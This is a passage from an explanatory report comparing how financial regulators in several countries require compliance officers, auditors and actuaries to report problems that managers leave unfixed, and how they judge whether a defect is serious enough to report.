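A head of compliance who fails to report a major violation promptly faces a warning and a small fine of up to RMB 30,000, or about $4,000. She must also report lesser violations and risks that have not yet led to a violation, but this penalty does not cover failures to report those. For any breach of the measures, however, the CSRC may also issue a warning letter, order training or declare her unfit for her post, which would surely worry her more than the fine. She also has an incentive to report, because the measures relieve her of liability for the company's violations if she has carried out her duties of review, supervision, inspection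 and reporting.

The rules for banks and insurers are more recent and, on this point, weaker. The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA) issued *金融机构合规管理办法* (2024), which took effect on 1 March 2025 and gave institutions a year to adapt. An institution that rejects the chief compliance officer's written opinion must put the matter to its board, as a securities firm must, and must also promptly report major matters to the regulator. Of the rules discussed here, only this one makes rejecting control staff's advice reportable in itself. However, the duty falls on the institution, so the managers who rejected the advice may be the ones who decide whether the matter was major.

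If the institution fails to report a major violation or a major hidden risk, the chief compliance officer must press it to do so. If it still does not report, the NFRA's rules say that she "may" (可以) report directly, whereas the CSRC's say that she "must" (应当), so an officer under the NFRA's rules cannot tell her bank's president that she is required to report. The NFRA can fine her up to RMB 100,000 for failing to press the institution, or up to RMB 200,000 if the breach endangers financial security and causes harm, but it has no basis for penalising her merely for not reporting directly. A cautious officer might still report, because she escapes liability for the institution's violations only if she has performed her duties diligently. In a summary of the 2024 draft, GE, CHEN and YI (2024), lawyers at Han Kun, likewise expected that diligent officers would not ordinarily be personally liable.

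A bank's president may also be its chief compliance officer. In its response to the draft measures, ASIFMA (2024), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, said it was unclear how anyone holding both posts could avoid a conflict of interest. The final measures still allow the arrangement, exempting the president from a rule that bars other chief compliance officers from running business lines, finance or internal audit. In such a bank, the person who refuses a fix can also be the person who may report the refusal. The NFRA can order an institution to appoint a full-time compliance chief, but only after the institution has broken the rules.

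The two regulators also protect the job and pay of compliance chiefs to different degrees.

| | Securities firms and fund managers (2017) | Banks and insurers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Early dismissal | Needs a proper reason, such as evidence that she has not been diligent; the company must tell the CSRC in writing 10 working days before the board meets | Needs a proper reason of the same kind; the measures require no advance notice |
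| Yearly appraisal | The board must ask for the CSRC's written opinion; other departments may not rate her, and business results may not count | The same limits on ratings by other departments, but the head of the institution may rate her |
| Pay, if she does her job competently | At or above the median for the company's senior managers | In principle, at or above the average for senior managers of the same rank and with the same appraisal result |

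The securities rules are better on each point. The CSRC's notice period of 10 working days is twice that in India's draft, and its say in the appraisal lets it question a board that gives a poor rating to someone who has just reported a violation. At a bank, a president annoyed with the compliance chief can give her a low rating, which also lowers her minimum pay. But the securities rules leave a gap when the post falls vacant. The chair or the chief executive fills in for up to six months, so the duty to bypass the company's leaders and report to the regulator would fall to one of those leaders.

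### Money laundering and the nominated officer

When the British regulators, the FCA and PRA, decided against a general duty to report in 2015, they noted that staff in regulated firms already have a legal duty to report knowledge or suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an employee who suspects a customer of money laundering must tell the firm's nominated officer, who is usually also its money laundering reporting officer. The nominated officer then decides whether to report to the National Crime Agency, the police body that collects such reports.

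The nominated officer personally commits an offence if a colleague's report leads her to know of or suspect money laundering, or gives her reasonable grounds to, and she does not pass on the required information as soon as practicable. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine, or both. As in Ireland, she has a defence if she had a reasonable excuse for not reporting.

Suppose a private banker's client brings in $2 million a year in fees, and a junior colleague reports that the client's money seems to come from a bribe. The banker would like the nominated officer to drop the matter. He may give her new information, such as that the money came from the sale of a house, and she should weigh it. But he may not veto her report, because the Act makes both the decision and any penalty hers. If the bank required his approval, he would be choosing whether she committed a crime, while earning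 a bonus from the client's business. Her duty begins when she becomes suspicious, so she does not have to wait for him to refuse anything.

The two stages also address much of the regulators' worry about anxious staff. Every employee has a duty to report suspicions, but only to one trained person inside the firm, who can discard the groundless ones before they reach the authorities. However, an officer who faces prison for wrongly discarding a suspicion may discard very few.

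In the United States, the duty to file a suspicious activity report falls on the bank, which generally has 30 days from detecting the facts that call for one. The bank's compliance officer prepares the report, and if a senior manager stops it, the bank is in breach. But the compliance officer has no duty to file in her own name, so she can't use the British officer's best argument against the manager, which is that the law requires the officer personally to report.

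The nominated officer's duty would do little about the sanctions gap, because it concerns suspicions about what particular people are doing with money, and the head of audit has found a fault in the bank's own software. Such a fault can also prevent anyone from forming the suspicion that the Act requires them to report. Defects in the controls come under the conduct rules instead. If a money laundering reporting officer neglects her oversight of the firm's anti-money-laundering controls, the FCA treats that as a breach of the second senior manager rule. A serious defect in those controls could also require disclosure under Rule 4.

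### The duties side by side

Only the British and Irish conduct duties apply directly to a head of internal audit. The Chinese measures and the money laundering law apply to other officers, who learn of an audit finding only if someone tells them.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Trigger | Must managers refuse first? | Deadline | Sanction for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 | Senior managers, including heads of audit, risk and compliance | Information the regulators would reasonably expect to receive | No | Promptly | General disciplinary powers, including fines |
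| Ireland, section 38(2) | Holders of posts that need the central bank's approval | Possible breach of financial services law, or hiding of evidence | No | As soon as practicable | No fine in section 38; apparently a ground for action under the 2010 Act |
| China, securities firms (2017) | Head of compliance | Violation or hidden compliance risk | No, but the company must first have failed to report | When the company has not reported "in time" | For major violations, a warning and up to RMB 30,000; the CSRC may also declare her unfit |
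| China, banks and insurers (2025) | Nobody; the chief compliance officer has only a right to report directly | Major violation or major hidden risk | No, but the institution must first have failed to report | None | None for not using the right |
| UK, money laundering | Nominated officer | Knowledge or suspicion of money laundering, or reasonable grounds for it | No | As soon as practicable | Up to five years in prison, a fine, or both |

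## How do staged reporting duties on external auditors and actuaries work?

A staged duty requires someone to report to a regulator only after the firm has heard about a problem and failed to deal with it. The clearest examples apply to external auditors and actuaries, not internal auditors. In the United States, a listed company's external auditors must report to the securities regulator if the company neither corrects a serious illegal act nor reports the failure itself. In Canada, an insurer's actuary, who calculates how much money it needs to pay future claims, must report to the supervisor if managers leave a serious financial problem uncorrected. By contrast, South African auditors report to the regulator before hearing the managers' answer, and bank auditors in the EU normally tell the supervisor and the board at the same time.

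### The American sequence

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in December 1995. It covers auditors of companies that file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it defines an illegal act as a breach of any law or of any rule with the force of law. The section, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 78j1*, sets out these steps:

1. The auditors come across information suggesting an illegal act. They determine whether one is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
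2. As soon as practicable, they tell the appropriate level of management and make sure that the audit committee is adequately informed, unless the act is "clearly inconsequential".
3. They judge the company's response. They must go further if they conclude that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that neither senior managers nor the board have brought about "timely and appropriate" remedial action, and that this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or their resignation.
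4. As soon as practicable, they report these conclusions directly to the board.
5. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditors a copy of the notice.
6. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditors have one more business day to send the SEC their own report. They may resign instead, but they must still send the report by the same deadline.

Suppose the auditors of a software company find $40 million of recorded sales that never took place. They tell the finance chief and the audit committee in early February. The finance chief promises to correct the figures but has not done so by mid-March. If the auditors report to the board on a Tuesday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Wednesday. If it does not, the auditors must notify the SEC themselves by the end of Thursday.

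The last two steps take two business days, but the argument before them took six weeks and could have taken longer, because the statute sets no deadline for a "timely" response. The auditors decide what counts as timely, and the audit committee whose response they are judging hires them and sets their fees.

The rule on resignation closes an obvious escape route. Without it, auditors could avoid a quarrel by leaving quietly, and the company could look for more accommodating ones. (The SEC later proposed a duty to withdraw for lawyers too.)

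Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against auditors over what they say in a report that step 6 requires. This protection does not cover auditors who go to the SEC before the statute requires it, which gives them a reason to follow the sequence. If auditors wilfully fail to send a required report, the SEC can impose a civil penalty on the accounting firm and on anyone else who caused the failure.

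Section 10A would probably not help with the gap in sanctions screening. The external auditors would first have to conclude that the gap was likely to be illegal, and then that it materially affected the accounts. A possible fine of $20 million would barely alter the accounts of a bank that earns $4 billion a year. The auditors would therefore have nothing to report under this section, even if the board refused in writing to fix the gap.

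### Few reports reach the SEC

The SEC received 29 reports from the start of the regime in 1996 to mid-May 2003, according to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress. Only six arrived before mid-December 1999. The rate then rose to about seven a year, and it seems to have stayed low. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review* (2025), a paperwork notice, put the number at fewer than ten a year. That was too few for the reporting requirement to count as a "collection of information" under federal paperwork rules, and the SEC let the requirement's approval under those rules lapse in 2021.

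The American accountants' professional body told the GAO that the most likely reason for the low number of reports was that managers or boards usually act once auditors bring them an illegal act. This is plausible, and it is what a staged duty is meant to achieve. But the body had not studied the question, and the number would also be low if auditors avoided reaching the three conclusions that oblige them to report. Some evidently did, since by May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, about one for every four reports it had received, and there may have been other failures it had not discovered. Of the six cases that settled, five ended in suspensions from practice before the SEC for between one and ten years, and the other in monetary penalties.

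The few reports that arrived were useful. SEC officials said they investigated all of them. Of the 29 companies named, eight had faced SEC action by May 2003 and ten were still under investigation. The SEC closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company was tiny or had stopped trading. Some companies took satisfactory remedial action after talking to the SEC, presumably the action their auditors had asked for. The reports are not public, so investors may never learn that one exists.

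The SEC also looks for reports that auditors should have sent but did not. Under the rules in force in 2003, a listed company that changed auditors had five business days to disclose the change, and certain disagreements with the old auditors, in a public filing. SEC staff checked these filings for signs of a missing report, so a company that dismisses its auditors to stop them reaching the final steps risks attracting attention anyway. There were about 2,800 such filings in the 2002 fiscal year, about half of them from clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stopped auditing listed companies in August 2002.

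### Canada's actuaries

Canada's rule for insurers comes closer to a duty to report an overruled concern. The actuary may work inside the company, and even the finance chief may hold the post if the audit committee vouches for the arrangement and the Superintendent, the federal supervisor of insurers, authorises it. Under the *Insurance Companies Act* (1991), as it stood in June 2026, the actuary must report anything she comes across in her work that, in her opinion, has a material adverse effect on the insurer's financial condition and needs to be put right, whether or not it breaks the law.

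Suppose an insurer has set aside $800 million for flood claims and its actuary calculates that it needs $950 million. She must report this in writing to the chief executive and the finance chief, and immediately send a copy to the directors. The finance chief refuses to add the $150 million because doing so would turn the year's profit into a loss. If the actuary thinks no one is taking "suitable action", she must immediately send her report to the Superintendent and tell the directors that she has done so.

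She must report once she thinks the response is inadequate, even without proof that the board has formally refused, so the finance chief cannot stop her by insisting that he is still considering the matter. But the Act sets no deadline for suitable action, and he may offer to add $50 million a year for three years. She might reasonably accept this if the floods are unlikely to produce claims soon. If she accepts it only to keep the peace, it would be hard to show that she had broken the rule, because the duty depends on her opinion.

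The actuary is not liable in damages for a report made in good faith. The directors can still dismiss her, but the company must immediately notify the Superintendent, and she must send both the directors and the Superintendent a written statement of why she thinks she was dismissed. Her successor's appointment is void unless he has asked her for that statement and either received it or waited 15 days without a reply. India's draft rules on the departure of control staff require notice only from the bank, whereas the Canadian rules also require a statement from the person dismissed.

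The Act does not give the insurer's head of internal audit a similar duty, but it requires her to meet the external auditor on request. The auditor could then ask her which findings managers have refused to fix.

The version of Australia's Insurance Act 1973 published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) requires an insurer's auditor to notify the supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), of attempts to influence the auditor unduly. Making the pressure itself reportable is useful where managers try to have a finding softened before anyone writes it down, instead of openly rejecting it. Auditors and actuaries also have an "additional duty" to give APRA information, beyond answering its requests. AUASB's *Non-routine Reporting Requirements*, guidance from the country's auditing standards board, tells auditors to make sure they understand these responsibilities.

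### South Africa tells the regulator first

South Africa places its duty on the individual auditor, rather than only on the accounting firm as Section 10A does. Under section 45 of the *Auditing Profession Act, 2005*, an auditor with grounds to suspect a "reportable irregularity" must report it in writing without delay to the profession's regulator, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA). According to the IRBA's copy of the Act, these include an unlawful act by someone responsible for managing the organisation that causes, or is likely to cause, it material financial loss.

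The auditor does not have to discuss the matter with the organisation first, a point that the country's Institute of Directors makes in guidance for audit committees summarised in Acts Online's *IoDSA Guidelines* (2025). The managers get their say afterwards. If the auditor sends his first report on 1 June, Acts Online's *Duty to report on irregularities* gives these deadlines:

- By 4 June he must notify the members of the organisation's management board in writing and give them a copy of the report.
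- By 1 July he must take all reasonable measures to discuss it with them, let them respond, and send the IRBA a second report. This must state that there was no irregularity, that it has stopped and adequate steps have been taken over any loss, or that it is continuing.

If the irregularity is continuing, the IRBA must pass the details to any appropriate regulator as soon as possible. Since 2021 the organisation has also been unable to remove the auditor until he has sent his second report, which protects him during the dispute but not afterwards.

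The South African regulator IRBA (2025) received 109 first reports between January and March 2025, far more than the SEC receives in a year. The comparison is rough, because auditors in South Africa report on many small organisations as well as listed companies. The IRBA's list of industries includes beauty salons and homeowners' associations, and many of the continuing irregularities concerned company law, tax or pension funds.

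The second reports are more informative. Of the 108 that the IRBA received, 75 described an irregularity that was continuing, 27 one that had stopped, and six a suspicion that proved unfounded. If the auditors had gone to the managers first, the regulator might never have heard of the last two groups, about three in ten of the reports. But some of the 27 organisations may have stopped only because the regulator already knew. Some of the 75 continuing cases are also not refusals, since an organisation several years behind with its tax returns may be unable to catch up in a month even if its managers are willing.

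South Africa's system is closer to the American one than it looks. The auditor reports first to the auditors' own regulator, the IRBA, and the Act requires the IRBA to tell other regulators only about continuing irregularities. A bank supervisor might therefore hear nothing about a breach that the bank corrected within 30 days. For that supervisor, the rule works much like a staged duty with a fixed deadline, except that the auditor reported the suspicion to the IRBA at the start.

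### BCCI and the duty on bank auditors

Europe's rule grew out of the failure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had concealed fraud on a huge scale. Regulators closed most of its worldwide operations on 5 July 1991, and questions soon followed about what its auditors and supervisors had known and done. British law already allowed a bank's auditors to report concerns to the Bank of England without breaching confidentiality, but did not require them to. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry, recommended making this a duty, and Britain did so in 1994.

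The EU took longer. In February 1995 its proposed directive was still held up in the European Community's decision-making procedures, according to *Banking Fraud* (1995), an article in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. The EU adopted the directive that June, and the FCA's glossary still calls it the "Post-BCCI Directive". According to the preamble, in the copy held by the legal database Lexploria, the duty is meant to strengthen supervision and protect the clients of financial firms. Member states then had to write the duty into national law. Luxembourg, where BCCI's holding company was registered, did so in 1999, according to a circular from its financial supervisor, the CSSF.

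The text in *Better Regulation* requires auditors to report promptly any fact or decision, discovered during their work, that is liable to be a material breach of the rules on a firm's authorisation or activities. The EU kept the duty when it rewrote its banking law in 2006, as the 2011 version of *Principles and Technical Instruments for Prudential Supervision and Disclosure* shows. The duty is now in Article 63 of the 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, which also covers facts that could affect the bank's ability to keep operating, or lead the auditors to refuse to certify the accounts or express reservations about them. The auditors must tell the bank's management body at the same time as the supervisor, unless there are compelling reasons not to. They are not liable for a disclosure made in good faith.

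In the screening case, an EU bank's external auditors would have to ask whether the gap was liable to be a material breach of the rules governing banks. They would not have to show that it affected the accounts, and it would not matter whether the business head had agreed to the fix. But the duty covers only what they come across during their work, and auditors checking loan values may never open internal audit's file on payments software.

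Balakrishnan, De George and colleagues (2020) examine later rules that gave auditors in several EU countries a larger role in bank oversight. The rules followed a recommendation by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. Supervisors argue that such rules reduce risk, but Balakrishnan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the rules work and warn of significant costs and unintended consequences.

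### Whom to tell first

The order matters most when managers act quickly or the auditor is wrong. This table assumes the problem is serious enough for each rule to apply.

| After the finding | US auditors | Canadian actuary | South African auditor | EU bank auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers fix it in two weeks | SEC need not hear | Superintendent need not hear | IRBA hears; other regulators may not | Supervisor hears |
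| Managers promise a fix but take a year | SEC hears if the auditors judge the response too slow | Superintendent hears if the actuary judges the action unsuitable | IRBA hears at once, other regulators after about a month | Supervisor hears at the start |
| Managers refuse | SEC hears within two business days of the auditors' report to the board | Superintendent hears as soon as the actuary judges the action unsuitable | IRBA hears at once, other regulators after about a month | Supervisor hears, whether or not they refuse |
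| The finding is mistaken | Managers can correct it privately | Managers can correct it privately | IRBA receives a report and then a correction | Supervisor has to look into it |

Telling the firm first gives managers a reason to fix the problem, because doing so can keep the matter private. It also spares the regulator most false alarms. If the regulator does receive a report, it learns that the firm knew about the problem and did not deal with it, which is usually a better reason to intervene than the problem itself.

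But this order lets managers hide anything they correct in time. A company could break the same law three years running and correct the accounts each time, and its auditors might never have to tell the SEC. Managers can also use the delay to prepare their story or, if they are dishonest, to destroy evidence. Delay does harm even when everyone is honest. In the screening case, each month spent arguing about whether the bank's response is "timely" would let through another 180,000 unscreened payments.

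If the auditor reports to the regulator first, managers have no chance to talk the auditor out of reporting, and the regulator can look for the same defect at other firms. This order seems better suited to fraud by the managers themselves, because reporting to them first would warn them. But it gives managers more reason to withhold information from the auditor. The first report is also less complete, because it lacks the managers' explanation. South Africa deals with this by requiring the second report.

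The American and Canadian rules would be stronger with South Africa's fixed 30-day deadline. Without one, an auditor or actuary has to decide when managers have taken too long to respond. She can always give them another week, and they will usually have a reason for needing it. With the deadline, she would only have to say whether the problem was still there after 30 days. Some managers who were making honest progress would also be reported, but she could note that progress in the report.

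## Which defects are serious enough to report?

Financial rules differ on which defects are "material", meaning serious enough to trigger a duty. Some set a monetary threshold, some depend on what the regulator would want to know, and Britain's pensions regulator has people grade each breach red, amber or green. The sanctions gap falls far below the usual thresholds, but under the pensions regulator's approach, the business head's refusal to fix it could be enough to make it reportable. By contrast, two US bank regulators have recently barred their examiners from turning a suggestion into a formal finding merely because the bank keeps declining it.

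### Numerical tests

The Philippine central bank, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas (BSP 1998), told banks to have their external auditors report, among other things, losses that "substantially reduce the capital funds of the bank". A later BSP list, in a copy on the website RegAlert, instead sets the threshold at actual or potential losses that total at least 10% of consolidated total assets.

A threshold of 10% of assets is easy to apply. If a bank has $100 billion in assets and its auditors expect losses of $11 billion, the finance chief can dispute their estimate, but he can't argue that losses of that size are too small to report. The threshold is also very high. Many banks have capital worth less than 10% of their assets, so losses that large could leave them insolvent. Auditors don't always have to wait until expected losses reach the threshold, because the list also covers fraud, material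 breaches of law and serious doubt about a firm's survival.

Accountants have long used a lower figure, 5%. Under this rule of thumb, an error in a company's accounts is immaterial if it is less than 5% of the relevant item, often profit, unless the circumstances are egregious. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this as a first step but warns that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A matter is material if a reasonable person would be substantially likely to consider it important. An error of 2% could therefore be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides an unlawful transaction or raises managers' bonuses.

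Some companies had been treating the threshold as permission to misstate their accounts by smaller amounts. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complaining that they "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then call them immaterial. Any published threshold encourages this. If auditors had to report every screening gap above 3% of payments, the business head would have a strong incentive to get the gap measured at just under 3%.

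But judgement can also favour managers. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied letters between companies and the SEC about accounting errors. In most cases, managers called the error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a large margin and in several periods. They tended to admit that it was over 5%. Some may have been right that the error was immaterial, but managers were using judgement to excuse large errors, when the SEC staff had wanted it to catch small ones that mattered.

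### What the regulator would want to know

The British test applies to firms as well as senior managers, and requires them to disclose what the regulator "would reasonably expect" to be told. For firms, this covers "anything relating to the firm" that meets the test, according to the principle quoted in National Law Review's *Openness and Co-operation*. The wording can cover problems that nobody foresaw when the FCA wrote it, and a problem can be reportable before it causes a loss. The test's weakness is that staff must predict the regulator's view, and the regulator decides afterwards whether they were right.

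More specific rules remove some of the guesswork. Under the FCA's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements*, a firm must immediately report any matter that could have a significant adverse impact on its reputation, including one that "may occur in the foreseeable future". News that a bank had knowingly left a sanctions gap open for a year would surely damage its reputation, so in the screening case the bank itself probably has to report the gap. The FCA also issues guidance on particular problems, and GRIP's *FCA updates guidance on when to make a notification* describes a recent change that widens when firms should consider telling the FCA about redress for customers.

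Under the FCA's *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules*, anyone who takes steps to influence a decision not to report counts as responsible for it, even if reporting is not part of their job. If a product manager persuades the compliance team that the screening gap is too small to mention, the FCA can hold him accountable for that judgement.

In the text on Revised Acts, Ireland's "material assistance" test depends on what the post-holder herself "believes", so she does not have to predict what a reasonable regulator would expect. The test is also hard to enforce, because a head of audit who wants to stay silent can say she thought the central bank would not find the information useful.

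Usefulness is also different from seriousness. A report of a small breach may be very useful to the central bank if it reveals a fault in software that ten banks share, while a report of a large breach may add little if inspectors are already investigating it. The Act allows the central bank to publish guidelines on how post-holders should decide whether to disclose. It could state in them, for example, that a serious breach always meets the test if managers have declined to correct it.

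### Red, amber and green

Britain's Pensions Regulator gives the fullest explanation of how to judge seriousness. Section 70 of the Pensions Act 2004, *Duty to report breaches of the law*, covers trustees, employers, professional advisers and some others. They must report when they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a legal duty relevant to running a pension scheme, and the breach is "likely to be of material significance" to the regulator (The Pensions Regulator, *Who must report*, 2024).

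The Pensions Regulator's *Decision to report* (2024) breaks "material significance" into four factors:

- **Cause:** whether the breach came from dishonesty, negligence, poor governance, ineffective controls, bad advice or a deliberate act.
- **Effect:** how many members it affects, and how much it changes their benefits or the information they receive.
- **Reaction:** whether the people in charge have acted promptly and effectively to correct the breach and its cause, and have told affected members where appropriate.
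- **Wider implications:** whether more breaches now look likely, or other schemes may have the same fault.

Reporters then use The Pensions Regulator's *Assess whether to report a breach of the law* (2024) to grade the breach red, amber or green. If any one of the four factors is serious enough, the breach is red and they must report it. If all four are benign, it is likely to be green and they need only record it. Anything in between is amber, and they weigh the factors and report if they have any doubt.

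Managers' response alone can decide the grade, since a breach is red if "inadequate steps are being taken to put matters right". In the regulator's examples, an employer's failure to keep up with its pension contributions is green if the trustees agree a payment plan that recovers the money, and red if the employer stops paying and no longer answers them. The missing sum could be the same in both cases. Prompt and effective correction normally makes a breach immaterial, but a breach that someone caused dishonestly remains significant even if it is corrected quickly.

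The regulator does not treat every refusal to spend money as a poor reaction. In one green example, for about two weeks a year, a scheme shows some members pension values slightly older than the law allows. The trustees consider an extra calculation but decide it would cost too much. They have in effect accepted a risk, and the regulator is content because the harm is brief and the trustees are working to shorten the delay.

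A reporter can point to these examples when a manager says she is overreacting. People who use the scheme seem to value it, since several respondents to a consultation urged the regulator to keep it, according to the law firm Travers Smith. But the red category is very broad if read literally. "Ineffective controls" as a cause can be enough for a red grade, and that would include much of what an auditor finds.

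Reporters do not appear to read it so literally. Shropshire Council's *2025/2026 Employer Breaches by RAG Rating* (2026) records 151 breaches by employers from April 2025 to February 2026, of which 114 were green, 37 amber and none red. The breaches may have been minor, but the figures would look much the same if graders were reluctant to choose red, the only rating that always obliges them to report.

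### The American move towards financial harm

A bank examiner who finds that a bank has refused to fix a defect must also decide whether the defect is serious enough to act on. In the United States, the usual formal finding is a "matter requiring attention", which goes to the bank's board and which the bank must correct. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, proposed a narrower test for these findings in October 2025. They adopted it, with some changes, on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November.

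The rule published by the OCC (2026) allows a formal finding on either of two grounds:

1. The bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and this has materially harmed its financial condition or "could reasonably be expected to" do so in current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also qualifies.
2. The bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law. Sanctions law counts.

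Financial condition means capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Damage to reputation counts only if it affects these, whereas in Britain it can be reportable on its own. The agencies refused to put a figure on "material" because they thought it would give false precision, but they set a lower threshold for large and complex banks. They intend to issue formal findings only for substantive violations of law, such as those that are widespread, form a pattern or have more than a minimal effect on customers.

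An examiner who sees a lesser weakness can make a "supervisory observation". The bank need not act on it or show it to its board, and the examiner cannot ask for a plan to address it. One commenter wanted examiners to be able to escalate an observation that a bank repeatedly declines to adopt. The agencies rejected this, saying banks should use their own judgement. An observation can become a formal finding only if circumstances change. Even failing to fix a formal finding is not in itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", the term for conduct that can lead to enforcement. Refusal does matter in one case, when a bank ignores an FDIC instruction to correct a minor violation of law. The FDIC may then make the violation a formal finding at a later examination.

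Supporters of the rule argued that too many findings concerned paperwork and other non-financial matters, which distracted bankers from larger dangers. The OCC expects to issue fewer findings and to save banks more than $100 million a year. A published standard should also help banks appeal findings. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* predicts less overreach by examiners, but says the rule's success depends on how the agencies implement it.

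Opponents replied that weak controls often come before losses, and that supervisors who wait until harm is likely may act too late. They also feared that banks would neglect controls in pursuit of profit, and that examiners would be unable to act on improbable but severe risks. The agencies answered that these critics had not shown a link between poor procedures and later financial trouble. They added that a formal finding requires harm to be reasonably foreseeable, not likely. In 2022, for example, examiners could have cited a bank's exposure to a sharp rise in interest rates, the kind of weakness that contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023.

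That is a good answer for interest rates, because an examiner can calculate what a given rise would cost the bank. It is less convincing for a screening control, because nobody can estimate the harm without knowing which payments went through. The OCC concedes that the narrower test could delay the discovery of problems and, in extreme cases, lead to a bank's failure, though it thinks this unlikely.

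The agencies dropped a plan to apply the new definition of unsafe practice to individual bankers, because one person's misconduct rarely threatens the finances of a large bank. Much the same is true of one faulty control, and the lower threshold for large banks only partly solves this problem.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). US examiners may therefore be less able to force banks to fix defects than the older statements on internal audit suggest. But the OCC and FDIC did not adopt a suggestion to stop basing formal findings on a bank's internal audit work, so an auditor's report can still lead to a formal finding.

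### Three tests on the sanctions gap

Suppose again that the bank in the screening case earns $4 billion a year and expects a fine of $20 million at most. The auditors then run a month of unscreened payments through the software and find four that went to sanctioned companies. The bank's lawyers raise the estimate to $60 million.

The table assumes that the law forbids payments to sanctioned companies but does not itself require screening. It also assumes that a bank regulator applies the four pensions factors to control defects, whether or not those defects break the law.

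| Is the gap serious? | Managers fix it in 60 days | Managers refuse for a year | Managers refuse, and auditors find four sanctioned payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of yearly profit ($200 million) | No: $20 million is 0.5% | No: still 0.5% | No: $60 million is 1.5% |
| Pensions factors | Perhaps amber: a control failed, but managers are correcting it | Red: inadequate steps to put it right | Red |
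| US formal finding | Probably not | Probably not | Probably: repeated violations of sanctions law |

The bank is so profitable that the 5% test never makes the gap reportable. At a bank that earns $300 million a year, the same failure to screen payments would be reportable under the test, because the original $20 million would be nearly 7% of profit.

The refusal affects whether the defect is serious enough to report under the pensions factors, but not under the US rule, where the four payments matter instead. The business head may therefore resist checking the skipped payments as firmly as he resists the fix, because nobody can show an actual violation without that check. The head of audit would do well to check a sample before arguing about deadlines. A sample would cost far less than the repair, and four matches in a month would suggest about 50 in a year.

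### Do small defects add up?

Most of these rules let people count defects together. The SEC staff tell companies and auditors to consider each accounting error alone and then all of them combined, and to watch for small recurring errors that add up to a material amount. The Philippine central bank's definition of a material weakness includes a "combination of deficiencies", as Philstar's *BSP issues new rules on external audits* (2006) reported. The US rule covers practices "alone or together with" others.

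The combined effect of control defects is harder to judge than that of accounting errors, which are sums of money an auditor can add. Suppose a bank's main screening misses 6,000 payments a day, but a second check covers 90% of those, leaving 600 unscreened. If the second check also fails, all 6,000 go unscreened. Two auditors who each looked at one check might both call their finding moderate, since each would assume that the other check worked.

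The Pensions Regulator looks for a common cause when several green breaches occur in a short time. Together they become amber, but they may turn red if they stem from missing controls and nobody is making much effort to fix them, or stay green if they stem from early problems with a new system. This works only if somebody keeps a list of green breaches. In a bank, that is usually the head of audit, who sees findings from every department. US examiners are less able to do this because the new rule stops them tracking whether a bank acts on their observations.

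### Does a refusal make the defect more serious?

A refusal makes a defect last longer, and this alone can make it more serious. Waiting a year instead of 60 days lets through about six times as many unscreened payments. The US test largely leaves out this difference, because examiners judge what would happen if the practice continued. They therefore initially treat a gap that the bank will close next month as being as serious as one that it plans to leave open for a year.

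Managers' refusal to fix a gap may also be evidence that it is serious. In the SEC staff's view, intent does not make an accounting error material but can be significant evidence that it is, because managers who deliberately misstate a figure presumably think investors would care about the true one. This reasoning applies only loosely to a refused fix, since the business head may honestly believe that the gap is trivial. It applies better if he also stops the auditors from measuring the gap or asks them to tone down the report.

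The cost of the fix helps to tell these cases apart. The SEC staff say that a company is unlikely to be acting reasonably if it leaves a known error in its books when correcting it would be cheap and quick, though it need not spend heavily to correct small errors. If two engineers could close the screening gap in a week, the business head's refusal would be hard to explain. If closing it required a $30 million rebuild of a system that the bank was about to scrap, he would have a much better case, at least if he paid for manual checks in the meantime.

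However, a manager's refusal to fix a defect should not be enough by itself to make it reportable. If it were, an auditor could make any trivial finding reportable by insisting on a fix, and managers would learn to agree to everything and let the deadlines pass. The Pensions Regulator avoids both problems by first requiring a breach of law and then looking at what people have done about it, whatever they promised. The best model for overruled concerns seems to be a minimum level of seriousness, above which a poor response can make a defect reportable. The American preference for leaving banks to their own judgement is reasonable for untidy paperwork, but less so for a defect that mainly endangers people outside the bank.

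A supervisor can also learn of refusals without asking anyone to judge how serious they are. A BSP circular requires the boards of quasi-banks (firms other than banks that borrow from the public) to consider their external auditors' findings and, within 120 days of the end of the year, send the BSP a resolution showing what action they have taken. The circular does not extend this to internal audit findings. If it did, a board that backed the business head would have to report its decision to the BSP in writing.

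## What has happened to staff who stayed silent and to staff who spoke?

In January 2025 a US bank regulator ordered two former internal auditors and a former risk officer at Wells Fargo to pay a total of $18.5 million, partly for not escalating what they knew about fake accounts. All three appealed, and by October the regulator had settled with them for $150,000 in total. It faulted the auditors for not telling the board, but never for failing to tell the regulator. It found that the risk officer had misled examiners who questioned her. Among staff who spoke up, a British bank's head of regulatory risk lost his job after warning the board, while a few American auditors and compliance officers have collected rewards.

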